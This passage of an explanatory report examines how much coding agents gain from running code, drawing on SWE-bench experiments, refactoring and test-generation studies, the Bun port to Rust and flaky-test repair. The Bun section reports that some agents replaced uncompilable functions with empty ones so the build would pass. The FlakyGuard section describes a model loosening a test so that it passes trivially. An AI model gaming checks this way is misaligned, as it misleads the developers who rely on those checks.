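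A reasonable estimate is that a strong commercial agent loses zero to five points on Python issues like these when it can't run code. A company that runs an open model on its own servers should allow for a loss of ten points or more, unless it has tested the model without code execution.

### Why running code changed so few results

To find out why execution had made so little difference, Lin and colleagues examined the attempts. They first looked at localization, or finding the code that needs to change. Before editing a program, agents often run it to reproduce the bug, and an error message may then name the faulty file.

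Running code barely helped agents find the right files to edit. On the issues that an agent failed both with and without execution, Claude Code found a correct file 85.7% of the time with execution and 84.5% without it, and Codex did so 90.9% and 89.1% of the time. On the issues that an agent solved under both settings, it edited at least one of the right files over 95% of the time in either setting, but these issues are a weaker test because an agent can rarely fix a bug without editing the right file.

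One reason is that these early runs often produced nothing useful. Claude Code made 164 early runs on issues it solved under both settings, and only 80 returned a clue such as a file name or line number. The others ended in set-up errors, timeouts or uninformative messages. Codex ran code before its first edit on only 9 of the 141 issues it solved under both settings.

Many attempts also ended after a single edit. Without execution, Claude Code made only one edit in 66% of its attempts and Codex in 58%. With execution, the figures were 54% and 60.5%. In single-edit attempts, a test run could only confirm the patch or reveal a problem that the agent didn't act on. Claude Code changed its code after a test run in 67.5% of attempts with free execution, and Codex in 31%.

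Agents also tend to write tests based on their own understanding of a bug, so the tests can miss the same cases as the patch. For example, the sales report stops at 30 December because its loop uses `range(1, 31)`. An agent changes this to `range(1, 32)`, writes a test for December and sees 31 rows. The test passes, but the February report now has 31 rows as well. The agent doesn't test February because it hasn't thought about shorter months. If it had, it would have written a better patch in the first place.

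Agents often seem to see tests pass while working on patches that the official tests then reject. Among the issues that each agent failed under both settings and on which it ran tests after editing, Claude Code saw at least one test run pass in 81% of cases and Codex in all of them. A single passing run at any point was enough to count, so the figures don't mean that the agents had tested their final patches thoroughly. The paper also gives conflicting totals for these failures (58 and 84 for Claude Code, 48 and 55 for Codex), so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

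OpenCode's weaker model ran tests after editing in only about half of its failed cases, and rarely got one to pass. Test output also filled up its limited working memory. On Verified, it produced a patch for 56 of 100 issues when it could run code freely, and for 76 when it had a nominal budget of one run.

### Do bigger fixes benefit more?

To test whether execution helps more with complicated bugs, Lin and colleagues grouped the Verified issues by how many separate blocks of code the developers' fix changed.

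| Blocks changed in the official fix | Issues | Claude Code, without / with execution | Codex, without / with execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 72.6% / 79.0% | 80.6% / 83.9% |
| 2–3 | 25 | 52.0% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 60.0% |
| 4 or more | 13 | 46.2% / 23.1% | 61.5% / 61.5% |

The benefit doesn't grow steadily with the size of the fix, and for Claude Code it reverses on the largest fixes. Lin and colleagues suggest that long test output may distract an agent when it needs to understand several pieces of code together. They go too far in concluding that the results refute the idea that complex bugs benefit more. The last row covers 13 issues, of which Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it, and a difference of three issues could easily arise by chance.

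The number of changed blocks is also a poor measure of how hard a bug is to diagnose. Renaming a setting may change twenty blocks and need no diagnosis, while a one-line fix to a cache can take days of investigation.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much it matters if an agent stops writing new tests but can still run the project's existing ones. The study analysed six models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a simple program in which the model works entirely through a command line.

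GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8% of the issues. Claude Opus 4.5 created them on 83.6% of tasks and resolved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. These comparisons can't show how much the tests helped, because a model may write more tests when it is less sure of its patches. The researchers therefore asked two models to write new test files and two others not to.

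| Model | Change in prompt | Issues resolved, before / after | Input tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 / 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 / 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 / 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 / 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in resolved issues is statistically significant, but Kimi K2 Thinking's true loss could be as large as 6.4 points and DeepSeek's as large as 5.8. Chen, Peng and colleagues say they haven't shown the two prompts to be equally effective. The agents could still run the repository's own tests and short commands, so these figures measure the effect of writing test files, not of losing execution.

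*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of how coding agents are built, concludes from the experiment that the way agent software organises testing (for example, running the project's tests after every edit) may matter more than whether the model chooses to write its own tests.

Much of the code agents put in their test files prints values instead of checking conditions. Claude Opus 4.5's test files averaged about 20 statements per task that printed a value and only 5 that checked a condition. An assistant that can't run code loses this run-time information as well as the tests.

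GPT-5.2 solved the same number of issues in both runs, but the outcome changed for 54 issues, or 11%, even though it could run code both times. It solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. In Lin's experiment, execution changed a similar share of outcomes for the commercial agents, 37 of 400, or 9%, so many of the 21 issues that appeared to need execution may just have gone better on a second try.

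### How far the benchmark represents everyday bugs

SWE-bench issues suit a write-only assistant better than many everyday bug reports do. Reviewers have checked that the descriptions in the Verified set are clear, whereas a developer may be told only that the site "was slow again this morning". The benchmark's tests must also give repeatable results, which excludes most intermittent bugs. Lin and colleagues expect execution to help more with performance problems and with security flaws that appear only when a program runs.

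Memorisation could also make execution look unnecessary, because the repositories are public and a model that remembers the official fix has little need to investigate. Lin and colleagues reasoned that an agent reciting from memory would write the same patch with and without execution. When they compared each agent's patches, only 24% of Claude Code's and 1% of Codex's were identical. This is good evidence against word-for-word recitation, but a model can remember which function contained the bug and still write the fix differently each time.

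They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B finished training before SWE-bench Verified was released and did no worse on average without execution. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Verified issues come from the original SWE-bench, published in 2023, and the developers' fixes were on GitHub before that. The model also resolves only about 10% of issues, so its resolve rate has little room to fall.

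The official tests are also flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. According to The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had test cases that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

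Faulty tests can hide a small benefit of execution, but not a large one, because they reject correct patches whether or not the agent ran any code. If 16% of Lin's Verified issues were impossible to pass, leaving them out would raise the commercial agents' average gap on that set from 2.5 points to about 3. Faulty tests matter more for Lin's finding about patches that passed the agent's own tests and then failed the official ones, because some of those patches may have been correct.

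*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) gives unreliable test infrastructure and variation between runs as further reasons to treat such scores with caution. A harder benchmark may still have these problems. On SWE-bench Pro, which has more difficult tasks that span several files, Qwen3-Coder-Next has a published score of 44.3%, but it reached 57.8% in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. The change in set-up affected the score almost as much as banning execution did in NVIDIA's experiment.

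Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models that Lin and colleagues tested. Newer models may read code well enough to close the remaining gap, or they may use test results better, which would widen it. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model in the same agent software with and without execution, on issues that appeared after the model's training ended.

### What execution costs

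Lin and colleagues analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench and found that the agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. The average ranged from 2 to almost 19, depending on the combination of agent and model. Each run takes time, and its output adds to the text the model has to process.

| Agent and issues | Tokens per issue, without / with execution | Minutes per issue, without / with execution |
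|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 69,000 / 158,000 | 8.9 / 17.1 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 63,000 / 167,000 | 9.6 / 20.6 |
| Codex, Lite | 409,000 / 473,000 | 9.5 / 10.3 |
| Codex, Verified | 539,000 / 544,000 | 12.1 / 12.1 |

The savings from not running code depend heavily on the agent. Without execution, Claude Code used less than half as many tokens and took about half as long. Codex saved little, because it ran fewer tests and spent most of its tokens on other work. Ludwig and colleagues found that attempts without execution contained 40% fewer tokens.

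Over all 200 issues, running code took Claude Code about 32 extra hours and yielded four more fixes, or eight hours per additional fix. The true number of additional fixes could be zero or several times larger. If running code instead added ten fixes per hundred issues, as it did for some of NVIDIA's models, each would take about 1.6 extra hours. An agent can work unattended, so even eight hours may be worthwhile for a bug that would otherwise take a developer a day. Neither figure includes the work of building and maintaining an environment that can run the project's tests.

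## Can new code, refactoring and tests be written without running anything?

A bug fix usually changes a few lines of a program that mostly works. Developers also ask assistants to explain code, write new features, reorganise old code and add tests. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1.8 million public code changes that three coding agents helped to write. New features were the most common kind of work for all three.

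An assistant can write new code and tests, and refactor existing code, using only the project's files. The risk depends on the size of the job and how soon someone would notice a mistake.

### Explanations and documentation

Most of the facts in an explanation of code are in the code itself, so a write-only assistant is at little disadvantage when explaining it. But it can't check its claims about how the program behaves, or any commands and examples meant for the reader to copy. One change in AgentPack includes an instruction for developers to run `npm install`, which downloads a JavaScript project's dependencies, before testing. An assistant can write that after reading the project's files, but only a trial on a clean machine would show whether the command is enough.

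Mistakes in documentation don't crash anything. Suppose an assistant reads the pandas version of the sales report and writes that it "returns one row for every day of the month". Under pandas 3, that is false if a day has no sales, but nobody will notice until someone relies on the missing row.

Reading code is also hard for models. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on eight kinds of software work. With SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.8% on questions about code, such as which functionality a change affects, and 16.5% on building new features. The two scores aren't comparable, because another model graded the answers against a checklist, while tests graded the features. A score of 56.8% means the answers missed more than two-fifths of the points on the checklist, and running the program would have supplied few of them. Newer models would probably do better.

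### Checks that don't run the program

Static checks analyse the code without running it. Four kinds of tool do most of this work:

- A parser checks that the text follows the language's grammar. It finds a missing bracket.
- A linter looks for suspicious patterns, such as a variable that nothing uses.
- A type checker compares the kinds of value that a function expects with the kinds it receives. It finds a call that passes the text "December" where the function needs the number 12.
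- A compiler translates the program into a form that a machine can run. In languages such as Java and Rust, it checks grammar and types along the way.

None of these would find the fault in the sales report whose loop uses `range(1, 31)`, because a loop that ends at 30 is valid code.

Some builds execute code from the project, so a company should check what the build does before letting a write-only assistant use these tools on the grounds that they never start the program. A Rust package can include a build script, which the standard build tool, Cargo, compiles and runs even when the developer only asks it to check for errors. Gradle's build files for Java are themselves programs, and some JavaScript linters load their settings by running a file in the repository. An assistant that is allowed to edit such a file and then start the build can run any code it writes there.

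### New code from a specification

In *Commit0*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared first drafts of new code with later revisions. They took Python libraries, emptied the functions and asked an agent to fill them in again from the documentation. The agent first drafted everything without regard to whether it would run. It then revised the draft using a linter and type checker, and again using the unit test results. The table shows the average share of tests that passed for 16 of the smaller libraries.

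| Model | First draft | After static checks | After running tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.8% | 18.8% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.6% | 11.6% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.1% | 1.8% | 5.0% |

Static checks hardly helped the best model and harmed the other two, which often introduced new errors while trying to fix the reported ones. Test results helped all three recover, though Llama never got back to the level of its first draft. On one library, cookiecutter, Claude's draft passed 108 of 367 tests, but its final version passed only 16.

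These models are now very old. The design probably exaggerates the value of running tests, because the same tests guided the revisions and decided the final score. Claude's last stage also cost $99, compared with under $2 for the draft, so some of the gain may have come from extra attempts.

Current models can build whole projects. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a written specification and an empty folder, and asked for a complete program that installs and works. The benchmark has 186 tasks in 11 languages, based on projects with a median of 7,360 lines of code. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every hidden test, and the median task has 38. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 67.7% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol on 61.2% and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 11.7%.

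The agents had no network access but could run their own code in every setting of the benchmark, so the scores don't show how well an assistant that can't run code would do. But Ding and colleagues report that the agents tended to reason longest near the start, then spent dozens of turns writing, testing and revising. For Opus 5, the longest stretch of reasoning typically came on the fourth turn of about 120.

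The quality of the specification matters too. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) sets a similar task but grades the result with the original project's own tests. When Ding and colleagues ran their 13 models on it, all but two scored close to 10%. They suspect that many of its tasks are nearly impossible because the tests require details that the specification leaves out. To avoid this in E2E-SWE, they wrote new tests and matched each one to a statement in the specification. A developer who writes a vague request may get a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, and running it won't reveal an unwritten requirement.

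### Why small errors add up

A model that is right 99% of the time sounds reliable enough to work without tests. But suppose a project has 100 components, each of which works with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they all work is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the project has at least one broken component 63% of the time, although on average only one component in a hundred is faulty. If running the tests lets the agent find and fix nine out of ten of those faults, each component works 99.9% of the time, and the chance that they all work rises from 37% to about 90%. For a one-component change, the chance of success would rise only from 99% to 99.9%, which helps to explain why execution can add little to small bug fixes and still matter a great deal for a large project.

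The same arithmetic lowers scores on strict benchmarks. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also gives no credit unless every test passes. On a task with 38 independent tests, a model that passes each one 99% of the time would pass them all 68% of the time. Opus 5's score on E2E-SWE is almost exactly that, but this doesn't show that it passes each test 99% of the time.

Real failures aren't independent. If an assistant misunderstands the format in which two components exchange dates, everything that handles dates may fail together. With the same 99% reliability per component, this clustering raises the chance of a perfect project above the 37% expected if failures were independent, but the projects that fail have more faults on average.

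Most changes are much smaller than this. The median change in AgentPack touches two files and 81 lines.

### Refactoring

Refactoring means changing how code is organised while keeping what it does. An assistant can usually read everything it needs, including every place that uses a function. What remains unchecked is whether the behaviour really stayed the same. Static checks help with some mistakes much more than others:

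| Mistake | Would static checks find it? | How it shows up otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A Java call still uses a function's old name | Yes, the compiler rejects it | The program doesn't build |
| The same mistake on an object in Python code without type labels | Often not | An error when that line runs |
| Two steps now happen in a different order | Usually not | Wrong results |
| Code builds a function's name from pieces of text | Usually not | An error when someone uses that feature |
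| A settings file still names a class that has moved | Usually not | An error at start-up |

For example, a shop's program contains the condition `in_stock(item) and reserve(item)`. Python evaluates the left side first and stops if it is false, so the program reserves only items that are in stock. An assistant tidying the code swaps the two sides. The types still match and the line looks equivalent, but the program now reserves items before checking the stock.

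Renaming a function can also break code that builds the function's name from text. Suppose a program chooses how to export a report with `getattr(report, "export_" + kind)`, which looks up a function called `export_csv` when `kind` is "csv". If an assistant renames `export_csv` to `write_csv`, a search for the old name finds nothing left to change, but the program fails when a customer asks for a CSV file. Looking up parts of a program by name while it runs is called reflection, and many frameworks use it to load the classes named in a settings file. An assistant that suspects this problem can often find these cases by searching for `getattr` or for part of the name.

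*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) measured how much automatic repairs and test feedback improve models' refactorings of Java methods from ten open-source projects. In the main experiment, 68.4% of the refactorings passed the projects' unit tests as first written. Simple automatic repairs, such as restoring a deleted import or closing a bracket, raised this to 80.3%. Letting a model read the remaining test failures and try again raised it to 93.4%.

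Static repairs therefore fixed nearly two-fifths of the faulty drafts, and repairs based on test results fixed two-thirds of the rest. Static repairs would probably fix a smaller share with current models, because the first drafts came from StarCoder2, an older open model, and stronger models leave out fewer brackets and imports. As in Commit0, the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to evaluate them.

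Cordeiro and colleagues attribute 15.3% of failures to wrong or inconsistent renaming, 9.7% to syntax and structure, 8.7% to types and 8% to variables used where they don't exist. Together these make up about 42% of failures, many of which a Java compiler could find. A compiler would help much less with the largest group, misunderstandings of the surrounding code (24.3%), or with refactorings that added new behaviour (13.7%).

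*RefAgent* (2025) reports an even larger difference, with 90% of refactorings passing their unit tests after repeated compiling and testing, compared with 44.5% for a single agent's first attempt. Its system also used several agents and gave them more context, so the difference can't be attributed to the test loop alone.

### Refactoring at a larger scale

Small refactorings often succeed on the first attempt. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), GPT-4o attempted each refactoring of Python classes ten times, and 8 out of 10 refactorings passed all their tests every time. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) contains 1,099 real refactorings and requires the result to compile, pass the tests and have the intended structure. *CodeTaste* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Codex scores 75% on SWE-Refactor, but the average refactoring in that benchmark changes only 1.1 files.

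Thillen and colleagues built a much harder benchmark from 100 large refactorings, in which the original developers changed an average of 91.5 files. The agents received detailed instructions and could run the tests. Automatic rules checked whether the old patterns were gone and the new ones were present, and the project's test suite checked whether the program still worked.

| Model | Rules satisfied | Tasks in which the tests still passed |
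|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43.0% |

The agents were better at making the requested changes than at keeping the program working. Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole repository, which is cheap but dangerous because replacing `total` with `sum` also turns `subtotal` into `subsum`. GPT-5.2 edited each place individually, which cost an average of $5.17 per task, compared with $3.46 for Sonnet 4.5.

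GPT-5.2 also ran the tests less often than Sonnet 4.5. Careful editing seems to have mattered more than frequent testing, which is encouraging for assistants that can write code but not run it. An editor's rename command would avoid the `subsum` problem without running the program, because it follows the language's rules about which names refer to the same thing. But someone still has to run the tests at the end, since even the most careful agent broke something in about a quarter of the tasks.

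Agents also struggle to decide what to refactor, and running code does little to help. When given only a general area to improve, none of the agents scored above 8% on a measure that combines passing tests with matching the developers' own choices. GPT-5.2's score rose from 7.9% to 15.1% when it was asked to write a plan first.

### Writing tests

An assistant can write a test by reading a function and its documentation, but someone has to run the test to find out whether it builds and passes. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examines 14,320 attempts to generate tests for 895 functions, using four models and four methods. About 90.0% of the results compiled and 80.3% ran successfully.

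Other studies find lower rates. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only 56% to 59% of model-written tests passed without repairs. *Context Matters* (2026) reports pass rates in an industrial setting of 54.6% for its own system, CATGen, and 30% to 44% for six alternatives. CATGen's tests ran 70.1% of the lines they were meant to test (line coverage).

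Build feedback helps a lot when a project is hard to compile. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) describes a system that generates tests for firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer. With up to ten rounds of repair, the system produced tests that built for 73 of 76 functions. Asking a model directly, without structured repair or help finding the relevant code, succeeded far less often.

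A team can generate many tests and throw away the bad ones. Meta's TestGen-LLM (2024), the best-known early example, kept a test only if it built, passed on repeated runs and covered code that the existing tests had missed. A write-only assistant can't check the last two conditions, but a CI server can check them later, so developers don't have to read the tests that fail these checks.

A serious weakness of these filters is that they can keep tests that expect the wrong output and discard tests that reveal the bug. Suppose an assistant reads the faulty sales report, sees `range(1, 31)` and writes a test that expects 30 rows for December. The test builds, passes every time and adds coverage, so the filter keeps it. A correct test that expects 31 rows fails, so the filter discards it. When a developer later corrects the loop, the test that was kept will fail.

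*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, reports that a test's expected result can match the output of faulty code and that filtering can discard useful tests. Measuring coverage solves neither problem, because a line counts as covered whether or not the test checks its result correctly. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* gives a figure of 15.6% for failures in which the test's expected result was wrong, and coverage tools don't detect these failures. To get the expected result right, an assistant needs a specification or a person who knows what the program should do.

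### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

One recent project shows what each kind of check adds when writing a very large amount of code. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and memory errors kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days.

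Sumner's account is not independent, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. However, outside evidence suggests that the port is in use. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun.

Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Claude also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, then tried the method on three files. The full translation covered 1,448 files, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, looking only for reasons it was wrong.

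During this stage Sumner barred the agents from using Cargo, because slow commands were holding them up. In effect they could only write code, though their reviewers were unusually thorough. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that this stage lasted about two days. Sumner said of the resulting code that "absolutely none of it worked yet".

Once the agents had untangled the dependencies between the program's parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, roughly one for every 33 lines of the original. Sumner had the errors saved to a file and divided among the agents, and The Pragmatic Engineer says that fixing them took about 12 hours. At first some agents cheated by replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones, since an empty function compiles, and Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this.

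The program still didn't work after the checks finally passed. At first its separate pieces wouldn't link, and once they did, it crashed on startup. An assistant that could compile the program but wasn't allowed to run it would have had to stop after linking.

The existing test suite guided the rest of the work. It was written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so it could test the Rust version unchanged. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first full run on the CI server, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and a day and a half after that everything passed on Linux. Sumner merged the port once the tests passed on all six platforms, and says he did not skip or delete any of them.

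The work before merging would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Few projects could easily copy the method, because it depended on a test suite that the Bun team had spent years building. The new code also imitated an existing program, so nobody had to decide what it should do.

Reading the code also caught real bugs. In one case, the Rust version freed memory while another library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a copy of Claude acting as reviewer spotted the error from the diff alone.

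Even so, 19 known regressions got past the reviewers, the compiler and the tests, and the team fixed them later. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so code inside its brackets always runs. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from the optimised version that users receive. One `debug_assert!` contained the code that added a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a web page during development. The released program therefore skipped that step, and page refreshing broke for some projects, although it still worked in the version developers use for debugging.

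## Why do flaky tests and other intermittent failures need repeated runs?

The bugs in SWE-bench fail the same way on every run, so one run can show whether a patch works. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. When it fails, developers can't tell whether their latest change broke something, so they usually run it again. This gets expensive. Engineers at the software company SAP report that reruns for one product, the database SAP HANA, take 500 hours of computing time a day, according to Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*

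An assistant that can't run code can sometimes find the cause of a flaky test by reading the code, but it can't find out how often the test fails or whether a fix has stopped the failures.

### What makes a test flaky

Many studies build on a list of ten causes of flaky tests that researchers compiled from 201 fixes in Apache projects, according to *A Large Language Model Approach to Identify Flakiness in C++ Projects* (2024). The table covers the main causes.

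| Cause | Example | Sign in the source | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and concurrency | A test waits two seconds for a background job that sometimes takes three | A fixed wait is easy to see, a missing one is not | The machine's speed and load, and the order of threads |
| Test order and shared state | One test leaves a discount switched on, and the next expects full prices | Often in a different test or a helper function | Which tests ran before or at the same time |
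| Unordered collections | A test expects database rows in a fixed order but never asks for sorting | Usually visible | How the database or language orders them on that run |
| Clocks | A test expects the current month to have 31 days | Usually visible, sometimes deep in the code under test | The date, time or time zone |
| Random numbers | A test draws a random price, which is occasionally invalid | Usually visible | The numbers drawn |
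| Network | A test loads a page from a live website | The request is visible, but not the reason it fails | The connection and the other server |
| Resource limits | A test needs more memory than a busy server has free | Rarely visible | The machine and whatever else it is running |

The most common cause of flaky tests varies between languages. In *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), faulty waiting caused 33.9% of 53 flaky tests and other concurrency problems caused 24.5%. In Python projects, test order causes 59% of flaky tests, according to *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022).

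### How many runs it takes

Suppose a test fails 1% of the time and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, 0.99ⁿ has to fall to 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So it takes 299 runs. The next table gives the number of runs for other failure rates and the total time at ten seconds per run.

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Time at ten seconds a run |
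|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.5 days |

Checking a fix takes just as many runs. If a fix for the test that fails 1% of the time did nothing, the test would still have a 99% chance of passing once, but only a 5% chance of passing 299 times in a row. A developer who thinks the fix has a 50% chance of working should raise that estimate to just 50.3% after one pass, and to about 95% after 299. Even 299 passes can't show that the fix is complete. If the fix only cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the test would still have a 74% chance of passing all 299 runs.

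A failed test that passes when rerun on the same code is flaky by definition, and a test that rarely fails will nearly always pass the second time. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) found that one rerun was usually enough to confirm that a failure was flaky, excluding tests that depend on the order in which they run. Being 95% sure that a test was not flaky took 170 reruns.

The formula fails when runs aren't independent. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) points out that order-dependent tests behave the same way every time they run in the same order. 299 runs in the usual order may therefore reveal nothing. A test that fails only on an overloaded server may pass indefinitely on a developer's laptop.

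A developer running tests for a suggestion-only assistant can use one command to run a test 299 times and count the failures, instead of sending a message after each run. But each new attempt at a fix needs another batch of runs.

### Making a rare failure happen every time

Once someone knows the cause, they can often avoid most of these runs. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the Java library Apache Commons Collections that writes two small files and checks that they are identical. Each file includes the time to the nearest second, so the test fails if the clock moves to the next second between the two writes. If the writes are 10 milliseconds apart, the test will fail about 1% of the time.

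Rafi and colleagues inserted a two-second delay between the writes, and the test then failed every time. The developers had fixed the test by comparing only the first line and the number of lines, and the fixed version passed even with the delay. One run of each version with the delay is therefore better evidence about this cause than hundreds of ordinary runs.

An assistant that can only write code could work out where to put the delay and leave the two runs to a person. But it would first have to identify the cause correctly, and a passing test wouldn't rule out other causes.

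### Can a model recognise a flaky test by reading it?

In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), Berndt, Kessel and colleagues showed GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b the code of individual Java tests and asked whether each test was flaky. The prompts ranged from the question alone to the question with six worked examples. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 1 for a perfect classifier and average 0 for random guessing.

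| Dataset | Tests | Flaky tests | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDoFT | 3,813 | 3,226 | 0.27 |
| FlakeBench | 8,574 | 280 | 0.17 |

GPT-OSS achieved both of the best scores, but both were poor. On FlakeBench, only about one in ten of the tests it flagged was flaky, and it missed nearly half of the flaky ones. The models were also inconsistent. With one prompt, up to a quarter of GPT-4o's verdicts on FlakeBench changed between repeats of the experiment.

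Two reviewers examined 50 flaky tests and rated how likely a skilled Java developer would be to spot the problem from the test code. They thought a developer would probably notice a test that relied on the order of unordered data. They thought a developer would be unlikely to spot the problem when a side effect of a helper function or the code under test caused it, or when the test didn't reset a shared variable. The ratings may overstate how easy the problems are to spot, because the reviewers could look up the fix when the problem wasn't obvious.

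The study shows the limits of reading one test in isolation. An assistant that writes code without running it could also read the helper function, and Berndt, Kessel and colleagues report that supplying the relevant code improved predictions in informal trials.

Missing information probably doesn't explain the low scores on FlakeBench either. Gültekin and colleagues trained two small models on the same benchmark, and each found 261 of 263 flaky tests in projects outside its training data. They suspect FlakeBench mostly contains tests with recognisable causes. On their own set of 54,468 tests from 57 projects, the same kinds of model did no better than a rule that labels every test flaky.

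### Repairing flaky tests at Uber

Li, Behrang and colleagues (2025), in *FlakyGuard*, describe a system that repairs flaky tests at Uber, in a repository with more than 100 million lines of Go code. It runs code at several stages:

1. It runs the test 1,000 times to reproduce the failure. If nothing fails, it runs the surrounding group of tests 1,000 times.
2. It adds logging to the program and records which functions call each other in the failing runs. This record is a dynamic call graph. A static call graph, which a tool draws from the source alone, also includes calls that the test never makes.
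3. A language model follows the graph from the test and picks out the functions that seem relevant. The system keeps at most five of these.
4. The model explains the cause and proposes a change to the test code.
5. The system runs the changed test as many times as in the first step and rejects the fix if any run fails.
6. A developer reviews any fix that passes.

Over six months, FlakyGuard attempted 1,115 flaky tests and reproduced 798 of the failures. It produced fixes for 380 of those (47.6%), and developers accepted fixes for 197, about 18% of all the tests it attempted. The check of 1,000 clean runs has at least a 95% chance of catching any test that still fails more than 0.3% of the time.

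Developers still rejected nearly half of the fixes that had passed this check. One test checks that the program calls a function named `UpdateInfo`, which starts in the background and sometimes hasn't run by the time the test ends. Given only the test code, the model changed the test to accept either one call or none. The new test would be stable, but it would pass even if the program stopped calling the function. FlakyGuard narrowed a graph of 264 functions to five, found the background call and made the test wait for it.

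Li and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing what code to show the model, using 295 tests whose failures they could reproduce.

| Code shown to the model | Tests fixed |
|---|---|
| The test only | 45.4% |
| The test and its static call graph | 50.5% |
| The test and its dynamic call graph | 53.2% |
| Functions the model selected from the dynamic call graph | 65.8% |

Replacing the static graph with the dynamic one added only eight fixes, while selecting the relevant functions added another 37. This suggests that a write-only assistant could get much of the benefit by reading selectively from a static graph. However, every method compared could run its fixes to test them, so the figures don't measure how well an assistant would do without execution. The models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old.

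### Race conditions

A race condition can cause intermittent failures in a product as well as in its tests. Suppose a shop has one teapot left and its program keeps the stock count in memory. Two customers order the teapot at the same moment. Both orders read the count as 1 before either sets it to 0, so the shop sells the same teapot twice.

The two orders have two steps each, so the steps can run in six possible sequences, four of which sell the teapot twice. The fault may still be extremely rare, because the gap between reading and writing lasts only microseconds. With ten steps in each order, there are 184,756 possible sequences.

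An assistant can spot that nothing stops the two orders from overlapping, and it can add a lock that makes one wait for the other. It can't tell from the source how often the fault occurs, or whether it caused a particular customer's complaint. Race detectors can help find such faults by watching how a running program uses memory. They report unprotected access even if the result happens to be correct, but they only check code that runs.

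### Failures seen only in production

Some failures appear only on the servers that customers use. An assistant that can't run code has to rely on what those servers recorded:

- **Logs** are messages that the program writes as it runs. They contain only what the developers thought to record.
- **Traces** follow a request through several services and show how long each step took. They can reveal a slow or missing step, but usually not the values of variables.
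- **Record and replay** tools save whatever could differ between runs, such as clock readings, network replies and switches between threads. They can then repeat the same execution exactly. One example is rr, which Mozilla developed for Linux programs.

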